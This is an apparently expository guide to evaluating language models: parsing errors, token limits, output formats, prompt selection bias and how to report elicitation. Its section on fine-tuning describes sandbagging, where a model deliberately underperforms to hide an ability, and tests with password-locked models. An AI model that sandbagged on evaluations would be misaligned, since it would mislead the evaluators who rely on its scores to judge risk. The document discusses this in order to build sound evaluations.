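
A score can fall after a change of prompt even though the model's answers are no worse. The parser may misread them, a token limit may cut them off, or the scorer may count an abstention as an error. A required output format may also interfere with the model's reasoning, and a small difference may be due to chance. A tester can look for signs of each of these, often in the saved outputs.

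### Answers the parser misreads

An easy check is to score the same saved outputs with more than one parser. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) does this with Qwen3-8B's answers to the 1,319 arithmetic problems of GSM8K. A parser that took the last number in the text gave 90.4% accuracy, one that looked for a particular answer marker gave 87.9%, and one that looked for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.6%, partly because it picked up intermediate results. When parsers disagree this much, someone has to read a sample of the outputs.

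A parser fault distorts a comparison between prompts when it affects one prompt more than the other. In a cybersecurity task examined in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the parser reads only the last line, so it misses correct answers that appear earlier in a CoT response. When a prompt includes exemplars, a model may continue their pattern after answering and invent another question. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) found that these invented questions misled an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer is right.

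Dwivedi and Soni's first parser made exemplars look more harmful than they were. A parser can also make them look helpful, as Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested open models on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box with a typesetting command, so "zero-shot" in their study means CoT without exemplars.

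The OpenCompass testing software ignored the boxed answer on GSM8K and took the last number in the output. This was often the wrong number when the prompt had no exemplars. Few-shot prompts scored higher because the exemplars made the models more likely to end their output in a form that the parser could read.

Cheng and colleagues first corrected only the zero-shot scores, by having the parser read the boxed answer. Zero-shot prompts then scored higher than few-shot prompts, but the comparison was unfair. They next applied the correction to every prompt and tried seven ways of choosing eight exemplars. For Qwen2.5 and most of the other strong models, accuracy with exemplars was about the same as without them, or lower. When they varied the number of exemplars for two Qwen2.5 models, the few gains on GSM8K were about 0.2 points, or three questions.

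They also replaced parts of the exemplars with "xxx" while still using the faulty parser. Scores fell as they replaced more of the text, but exemplars that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is ..." still helped. When they replaced everything, scores returned to the zero-shot level. We would expect this pattern if the exemplars had mostly taught the models how to finish an answer.

Exemplars did improve the reasoning of some weaker models. With corrected scoring, Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B all did clearly better with them. For Qwen2.5 models, exemplars with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than the standard ones, and occasionally better than no exemplars.

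Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars, but their error counts suggest otherwise. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 91 questions wrong both with and without exemplars, 92 only without them, and 91 only with them. The exemplars changed the result on 183 questions, but the gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out. The model therefore can't have ignored the exemplars, though this doesn't show that it learned anything from them, because a trivial rewording might have changed as many results.

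### Outputs cut off by a token limit

CoT needs more room than a direct answer, so a limit on output length can make CoT look harmful. Verma varied only this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K:

| Maximum new tokens | Accuracy | Outputs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

Evaluators can check whether the token limit lowered a score by recording why each output stopped, then raising the limit until very few outputs reach it. In a second run, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of the 1,319 answers and did not improve accuracy. Models trained to reason need a higher limit. With its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all 256 on reasoning and never reached an answer.

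*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows how much of a large drop in accuracy can come from the output token limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% of 100 hard mathematics problems with a short CoT prompt, but only 52.5% when it had to write its analysis in JSON with many required fields. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of the JSON outputs reached it. When the limit was 8,192, only 2% reached it, and accuracy recovered to 84.0%.

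Fan reports no parsing failures, even though nearly half of those outputs were incomplete. When the parser couldn't read the JSON, it took the last number in the text, which could come from an unfinished calculation. A low failure rate therefore shows only that the parser usually found a value, whether or not the model had finished its answer.

### Formats that interfere with reasoning

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy also fell with the JSON prompt, from 62.3% to 34.3%, but none of its outputs reached the limit, and raising the limit made little difference. Fan also tried a prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, which gave 53.7%. So about 9 points of the loss came from the longer instructions and about 19 from the JSON format.

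A tester can check whether a format is interfering by letting the model reason freely and converting the result afterwards. In a separate set of runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.6% with CoT, 37.4% when it reasoned in JSON and 56.7% when it reasoned first and wrote the JSON later. The model did reach worse answers when it reasoned in JSON, but that doesn't mean it lacked the mathematical ability. A format can also leave no room for reasoning. GPT-4o scored 17% when the JSON had a field only for the answer and 59% when it also had a field for reasoning.

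Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found similar losses in six open models and recovered most of them by separating the reasoning from the formatting. Their original parser had exaggerated the losses in mathematics because it missed correct answers written in unfamiliar markup, so they switched to an LLM judge. In their tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher when a format was required, which fits with Fan's result if the token limit caused most of the drop there.

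Fan's claim that stronger models can handle the format without loss is less well supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the full JSON prompt in one set of runs, but 60% and 63% in later repeats, while its scores with simpler prompts stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the company's servers, but it isn't obvious why that would affect only one prompt.

### Prompts that sound like a test

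Some prompts change the style of an answer much more than its accuracy. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks with exam-style prompts that asked it to show its working and with everyday requests that asked only for the answer.

On arithmetic problems at medium reasoning effort, the exam prompt lengthened the reasoning by 363 characters, and accuracy rose by 2 points. At high effort, the reasoning grew by 296 characters and accuracy rose by 12 points. The share of responses containing only the answer fell by about 40 points, which is unsurprising because the exam prompt included an instruction to show working.

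Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the exam prompt changed how the model presented its answers more than how well it solved the problems. But with 50 runs per condition, the standard error of a difference in accuracy can be as high as 10 percentage points, so they can't rule out a useful gain. They also can't separate the effect of the exam-like wording from the effect of the request for reasoning.

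On a code-repair task at high effort, the exam prompt raised the share of repairs in the required wrapper by 26 percentage points but did not change the share that passed checks on the code itself. Scoring only the format would have made the prompt look much better. Each condition had only 19 items, but the example shows why format and content need separate scores.

How a scorer treats abstentions can have an even larger effect. In a task that asked for references, the everyday prompt allowed the model to say it was unsure, and the responses scored 100% although nearly three-quarters of them gave no reference. The exam prompt required exactly three references, and at most 35% of responses complied.

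Ordinary accuracy gives abstentions no credit, so the tester should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for each prompt. If right answers fall and abstentions rise by the same amount, the model has become more cautious but isn't giving more wrong answers.

### Checking the "Prompting Inversion"

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reported that a prompt full of rules helped GPT-4o but hurt GPT-5. The rules told the model to use only the information in the problem, avoid outside common sense, show every step and label its final answer. This is the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K:

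| Model and number of questions | Question only | CoT | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5, 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.00 | 96.36 | 94.00 |

The four-point gain for GPT-4o could easily be chance. Khan describes four questions that CoT got wrong and the rules got right. If no others changed, the exact two-sided test, which treats each change as a coin toss, gives

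```
p = 2 × (1/2)^4 = 0.125
```

The evidence may be even weaker, because Khan's breakdown of errors implies that the rules also caused two new mistakes. In that case, six questions improved and two got worse, which gives p = 0.29.

Khan's examples have problems too. In one supposed CoT failure, about the distance a runner covers, both prompts gave the correct answer of 540 metres. In another example, the model had to give the next number after 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. The CoT answer was 17, which continues the pattern of adding 1, 2, 3 and 4. Khan marks it wrong because a rule stated in the question gives 18, but that rule doesn't fit the numbers listed.

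The parser may also have favoured the rules prompt. Khan's first version took the last number in each response and misread about 15% of them. The replacement looks for the label "Final Answer:", then for a boxed answer, and takes the last number only if neither is present. Only the rules prompt asked for the label. Khan's example of a misread answer, "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)", would still be read as 40 in an unlabelled CoT response. Some of the gain on GPT-4o could therefore come from easier parsing.

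For GPT-5, the loss is harder to dismiss. The rules got 31 fewer questions right than CoT did, and the parser should have favoured them here as well. Treating the two runs as independent,

```
standard error = sqrt(0.9400 × 0.0600/1317 + 0.9636 × 0.0364/1317)
               = 0.0083
difference     = 0.0236, or about 2.8 standard errors
```

A paired test would probably give stronger evidence, since some questions are hard under any prompt. But the model scored exactly the same with the rules as with the question alone, so the rules seem to have only cancelled the benefit of CoT.

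At least one of the new errors Khan counts was an abstention. When asked about lemonade sold "at the same price" on two days, the model treated the phrase as ambiguous and answered "Cannot determine". This was a poor response to an easy question, but a user would probably prefer it to a wrong number.

It is also unclear which model Khan tested. The identifier given for GPT-5, "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", is dated about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. Khan ran each question only once per prompt, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the prompt. There is reasonable evidence that the rules did worse than CoT on this model, but much less for an inversion, which also requires the gain on GPT-4o to be real.

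### Is prompt sensitivity mostly a scoring artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring faults explain much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompt wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With an LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

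The conventional method compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options instead of reading its written answer. This can fail badly if the model would normally begin its response with something else. Verma found that one version of this method gave a score of 21.1% on MMLU, below the level of guessing, while other methods gave 75% to 77% for the same model. Gemma's low of 25% is also close to what guessing would produce.

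Hua and colleagues also say that Gemma's accuracy under the judge varied by 17 points, but this can't be right, because a 17-point range across 12 scores requires a standard deviation of at least 3.5. They probably meant 1.7 points, which would support their argument better.

Conventional scoring was not always at fault. On MATH, a parser that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, likewise found that average accuracy on MMLU, scored against its answer key, ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% over four wordings.

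Other studies still find substantial effects. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning can alter both scores and the ranking of models, including in larger models and under different reasoning settings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that LLM judges are also sensitive to wording. Rewording a judge's instructions changed its verdicts and sometimes reversed the ranking of the models it was judging. Hua and colleagues, however, gave their judge the correct answer to compare responses with, which is easier than rating quality, and human markers closely agreed with its verdicts.

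The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) separates variation in a model's average score from variation on individual questions. Hua and colleagues' averages were stable, but when people marked a sample of the answers, only 73% of the questions had the same result under all 12 prompts. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the figure was 52%. The model's answers did depend on the wording, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average, as they did when Cheng and colleagues added exemplars to Llama 3.1 8B.

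Hua and colleagues varied the wording and answer format but did not test adding exemplars or reasoning. Their results give good reason to distrust a large drop in score until someone has checked the scoring, but they don't show that losses from added structure are usually artefacts. Messing recommends treating a switch from direct answering to CoT as a separate design choice, because it may change what the test measures as well as how the parser reads the answers.

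## What a score under one prompt shows about a model's capability

Once an evaluator has dealt with parsing errors and answers cut off by the token limit, a score measures how often the model was right under one prompt. But evaluators usually want to know how well the model can do at its best, how well it does for an ordinary user, or how reliably it does the task.

The answers can be far apart. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly with a plain prompt, 75% when the prompt asks for reasoning, and 85% with a prompt that an expert spent a week refining. If 80% of users write the plain prompt, 15% ask for reasoning and 5% have the expert's prompt, the average accuracy that users get is

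```
0.80 × 60 + 0.15 × 75 + 0.05 × 85 = 63.5%
```

An agency worried about misuse needs the 85% figure, because a determined attacker would also look for a good prompt. The agency should try many prompts and may use a different one for each model. A company choosing a model for its staff needs the 63.5% figure, so it should collect prompts its staff write and average the scores across them. To measure reliability, a tester should choose the prompt that people will use and ask every question many times with that same prompt.

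*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also makes the prompt depend on the purpose. It tells evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. It also warns that how evaluators combine repeated attempts affects what a test measures. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, its mean score is 30%, its chance of at least one success in ten tries (called pass@10) is 97%, and its chance of ten successes is 0.0006%. Someone who can easily check each attempt, as a hacker can by running the code, may care only about pass@10.

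### From a score to a capability

A common argument about what a model can or can't do has four steps:

1. A capability is whatever some feasible elicitation method brings out.
2. A score under one prompt is therefore a lower bound on the capability.
3. A more elaborate prompt gives a tighter bound.
4. So a low score under an elaborate prompt shows that the capability is absent.

The first two steps are easier to check in symbols. Let A(e) be the model's true accuracy under elicitation method e, and let E be the set of methods that the people of concern could use. Then

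```
capability = max over e in E of A(e)

so   A(e) ≤ capability   for every e in E
```

The first premise depends heavily on who the people of concern are. AISI considers attackers who vary in prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that testers who stand in for such people must be at least as capable. A hundred full-time contractors may well be more capable than the lone terrorists they represent, but not more capable than everyone who works on an openly released model. E also grows as people publish new methods, so a model's capability in this sense can rise while its weights stay the same.

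*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead credits a model with a capability only if its average performance over many questions and prompts is well above a baseline and remains so under small changes in wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum probability of success, to exclude lucky guesses. If capability is an average over prompts, the second premise fails, because one prompt can score above the average. For example, the expert's 85% is not a lower bound on the 63.5% that users typically get. The average is the better definition for predicting ordinary use, but assessing misuse calls for the maximum.

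If capability is defined as the maximum, the second premise is necessarily true, but only for true accuracy. A measured score of 70 out of 100 has a margin of error of about nine points, so it supports a lower bound nearer 61%. Guessing or a fault in the test can also raise a score. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tells evaluators to look for memorised answers and for bugs that give a wrong solution a high score.

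### Does more structure bring a score closer to the maximum?

The best evidence for the third premise comes from a study of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks with a public leaderboard. HELM's creators deliberately chose simple, generic prompts to encourage models that need no special wording. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) argue that a single fixed prompt of this kind can understate what models can do.

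They tested six models on seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and medicine, with five kinds of prompt. The first was HELM's own zero-shot prompt and the second put the same instruction into a different layout. The third added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The last two came from automatic optimisers that also used reasoning: BFRS, which tries random sets of exemplars, and MIPROv2, which searches over instructions as well. The table gives each model's average accuracy in percent:

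| Model | HELM prompt | CoT | Highest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

The best prompt beat HELM's by about six points on average, and CoT alone produced nearly all of that gain. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 66.2% with CoT, which added only 164 tokens to the prompt, and 66.3% with the optimisers, which added about 1,800. o3-mini, a model trained to reason, scored highest on average with the second prompt, which had neither exemplars nor a request for reasoning.

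This is good evidence that a prompt without CoT understated what most of these models can do, as we would expect on tests with so much calculation, but weak evidence that adding anything beyond CoT helps. Aali and colleagues limited outputs to fewer than 200 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, so a longer limit might have shown a larger gain.

The same study contains a clear exception to the third premise. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% with HELM's prompt and 68.5% with CoT, but only 56.5% with the prompt from MIPROv2. The test had 1,000 questions and a margin of error of about three points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. One possible cause is that the optimiser compared its candidate prompts on only 35 questions. A score on 35 questions has a standard error of about eight points, so a bad prompt can score well by chance.

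Other work shows that elaboration often makes prompts worse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, and tested every version on 600 questions not used to choose between them. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), CoT and the more elaborate Algorithm-of-Thought helped GPT-5-Thinking on a planning task but hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With either method, GPT-5-mini declined to give a solution or asked for clarification much more often.

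The third premise confuses adding a prompt to a search with replacing one prompt by another:

```
max(A(plain), A(elaborate)) ≥ A(plain)     always true
A(elaborate) ≥ A(plain)                    sometimes false
```

Replacing a plain prompt with an elaborate one can lower the best true accuracy an evaluator finds, while running both can't. On MMLU-Pro, Llama was less accurate with the MIPROv2 prompt than with the simplest prompt, so an evaluator who ran only the MIPROv2 prompt would have had a looser lower bound on its capability than one who ran the simplest.

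A lower bound of 56.5% is compatible with a capability of 70% or 90%. It can show that an ability is absent only if the evaluator has some other reason to think that the prompt brings the model close to its maximum. The belief that more structure always brings the model closer was supposed to be that reason. That belief is false, and even if it were true, a more structured prompt could still leave the model far from its maximum.

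In *CME-SpectrumBench*, Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) asked models to read quantities such as electron energies from noisy simulated measurements, usually after three solved examples. An answer scored 1 if it was exact and 0.5 if it was off by a typical experimental error. The best model averaged 0.34 when it had to work from numbers in the prompt. When models could write and run code on the same data, scores reached 0.46, about the same as a program that a graduate student had written over three days (0.45). The low score without code showed that the models had difficulty reading large tables of numbers, but it would have been a poor guide to whether they could help a physicist.

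### Taking the best of many prompts

If no single prompt reliably gets close to a model's maximum score, evaluators can try many prompts and report the highest result. That result tends to be too high, because it comes partly from a good prompt and partly from luck.

Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and an evaluator tests each on 100 questions. If their errors are independent, each score has a standard deviation of

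```
sqrt(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points
```

The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

```
70 + 1.54 × 4.6 = 77%
```

The evaluator would report a seven-point gain from choosing among equally good prompts. By the same calculation, the expected best score is about 88% with 16 questions, 74% with 256 and 72% with 1,000.

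An evaluator normally tests all the prompts on the same questions, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by sqrt(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias, which makes the expected best score on 100 questions 73.5%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang measured it in their rewriting experiment, where a program kept a rewrite whenever it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. The final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on fresh ones when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Hu and Tang also examined MIPROv2, the optimiser from the HELM study, and another optimiser, GEPA. With 16 validation questions, the validation scores overstated the gain by up to 7 points for MIPROv2 and up to 26 for GEPA.

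The bias is not always this large. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. When they scored the best prompt on the same questions used to pick it, the results were 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. But the reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and the weights are nearly equal. A prompt that scores ten points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. Much of the gap may therefore exist because the best prompt really is better than the average one. When they scored the top prompt on different questions, the results were only 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than on the questions used to pick it, which is a better estimate of the winner's curse in their data.

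Developers can produce the same bias without meaning to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which map texts to points, and found that most of the scores developers reported were above the median over a range of plausible prompts. It calls this selective reporting "prompt hacking" and notes that a developer may simply have reported the prompt that worked best during development.

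#### A separate development set

The standard solution is to run all the candidate prompts on a development set, pick the best scorer, and run only that one on a separate test set. In the example with ten equally good prompts, the winner would score about 77% on the development set and, on average, 70% on the test set.

This is necessary for prompts even though the model's weights never change to fit the answers. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the researcher's choice of prompt depends on the development questions, which is enough to bias the score on them. For the same reason, an evaluator who revises the prompt after a disappointing test score and tests it again has turned the test set into a second development set.

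The International Network recommends experimenting freely on two to five questions, then, as a rule of thumb, tuning the prompt on 70% to 80% of the rest and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final score. These shares work badly on small benchmarks. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, and a score near 70% on that many would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Hu and Tang found the same problem when they scored the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points. On a small benchmark, it may be better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere and use the whole benchmark for the final score.

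A small development set also makes it easy to choose the wrong prompt. A held-out test then gives an unbiased score for the chosen prompt, but that prompt may be far from the best available. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) examines how the ranking of prompts changes with the random seed and the number of test questions.

### Comparing two models

The prompt can determine which of two models scores higher. In Dwivedi and Soni's news experiment, Llama 3.3 70B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 0.907 to 0.525 with no exemplars and lost by 0.635 to 0.866 with two. In the HELM study, rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. Some of these changes were between models that were almost tied. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 84.0% to 81.1% with HELM's prompt and trailed it by 83.1% to 90.7%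 with CoT. Gemini's lead with HELM's prompt may have been due to chance, but the gap between the models shifted by more than ten points, which is too much to attribute to chance.

*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which merely reformatting a test, without changing its meaning, moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard.

Giving every model the same prompt seems fair, but it favours any model on which someone developed that prompt. Three studies of automatically improved prompts show how unevenly they transfer:

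- In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), a prompt made from a model's own reasoning raised its score by 3.5 points on average, while one made from another model's reasoning raised it by 1.3.
- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tested 11 models on logical inference between sentences, a prompt optimised for one model lowered the accuracy of the others by 1.4 points on average.
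- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving a prompt to another model raised the average score on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 cases and lowered it in 16. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. An evaluator who keeps an old prompt to keep scores comparable may miss real progress. In Khan's tests on 100 arithmetic problems, GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4o with the prompt full of rules but six points higher with CoT. That sample is too small, and the scoring too doubtful, to measure progress confidently. The HELM study has a firmer example. Qwen3 4B came out eight months after Llama 3.3 70B and is about 18 times smaller. On MMLU-Pro, it trailed by 20 points with HELM's prompt but by only 2 with CoT, so the old prompt hid most of what small models had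 gained.

A developer can just as easily make the opposite error by refining a prompt for its new model and comparing the result with the old model's published score. Some of the apparent progress then comes from the prompt. An evaluator can avoid both errors by running the same plain prompt on each model and then spending equal effort tuning a prompt for each.

### What evaluators prescribe

AISI's checklist for its own elicitation experiments includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, preventing test questions from leaking into the tuning data, and fixing glaring failures before drawing conclusions. It also includes trying every prompting technique that might help, including CoT, and recording the ones that did not. Without that record, a method that hurt one model might look untested. AISI puts this much work into elicitation because research suggests it can improve performance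 as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

METR's March 2024 guidelines for testing AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, divide failures into three kinds. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal to attempt the task. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept. A tradeoff has a fix that helps on some tasks and causes problems on others. METR's example is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, which closely resembles the non-monotonic effects of CoT.

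The evaluator works through the failures on a development set and then runs the test set. The evaluator may still fix spurious failures on the test set by hand, or even count them as successes, but must count real failures as failures. If the development score is far above the test score, this suggests overfitting, and the evaluator should try a version of the agent with less tuning. Finally, the evaluator declares that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

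These guidelines deliberately lean towards a high score, because METR wants to know what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. That suits an assessment of danger, but it would mislead a company choosing a product, because the company's staff will run into the refusals and bugs that METR's evaluators repair. METR also described the guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

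The International Network's document covers automated tests of models, while other guidance covers agents. It builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency, called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for public comments on the draft by 31 March 2026. Besides the three-way split, the International Network asks evaluators to record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the score. It also tells them to read the outputs of failed runs, since an average can hide misread instructions and subtle refusals.

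### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that even a thorough search over prompts misses, because it changes the model's weights rather than only the text the model reads. These can include abilities that a model withholds by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Redwood Research sets out what each method must assume before a low score can count as evidence that a model is safe. An evaluator who relies on prompting a version of the model trained to help with any request must first list the ways the model might underperform. That training must have removed most of them, and the evaluator must have good reason to think the rest, such as sandbagging, are unlikely.

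Fine-tuning on the task replaces the last assumption with three others: the model underperforms on the training tasks as well as on the test, training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour. Any of these can be false. For example, if an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the training never penalises a model that sandbags on only one of the other five.

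Training a model to imitate people can fail for the same reason that exemplars can: it can replace a method that suits the model better. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts might have done worse.

Fine-tuning can also create the opposite problem, because it may teach the model an ability it did not have. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. By that definition, success after extensive fine-tuning does not show that the ability was latent. This may not matter for a risk assessment, because if thieves could steal the weights and train the model for a week, whatever it could do afterwards is part of the risk. Prompts and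 tools are usually the relevant methods when users can reach the model only through a company's website.

Evaluators can test an elicitation method on a model whose abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* does this with models trained to hide an ability, and METR suggests a similar check with a "password-locked" model, which performs well only when the prompt contains a password. If a method fails to recover the hidden ability, its failure to elicit an ability from another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Success is encouraging, but an ability hidden for other reasons may be harder to elicit than one that researchers hid themselves.

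Failure under several different methods is much stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure under one prompt. A model that fails a task with a plain prompt, with reasoning, with tools, and after fine-tuning on similar tasks probably lacks the ability, at least when used by people with the same resources as the testers.

### What a report should state about its prompts

An evaluation report should begin by stating the purpose of the test and whose use of the model it is meant to represent. It should print the full prompt, including any exemplars in their original order, and say who developed the prompt and on which model. It should also list the prompts the evaluators tried and dropped, since a best score means little unless readers know how many prompts were tried. Aali and colleagues want leaderboards to show results under several prompts, and suggest that evaluators disclose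 how much effort they put into searching for prompts.

Readers also need to know which questions the evaluators used to choose the prompt and which they used to score it. The evaluation report should list the settings that affect the output: the exact model version, provider, temperature, reasoning effort, token limit, number of attempts and method of combining them. It should also give separate counts of wrong answers, abstentions, unreadable outputs and outputs that reached the token limit.

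A result from a plain prompt should appear beside the result from the tuned one, on the same test questions. An invented example might read:

```
We compared 12 prompts on 300 development questions and ran the
best one once on 200 new questions. The model answered 41%
correctly (95% interval 34% to 48%), against 37% with a plain
prompt. We did not try fine-tuning or tools.
```

A reader can tell from this that the tuned prompt's advantage may be due to chance and that the model might do better with tools. To conclude that the model lacks an ability, the evaluators should also describe how it failed, what they did to fix the failures, and whether the same methods have brought out a known ability in a comparable model.
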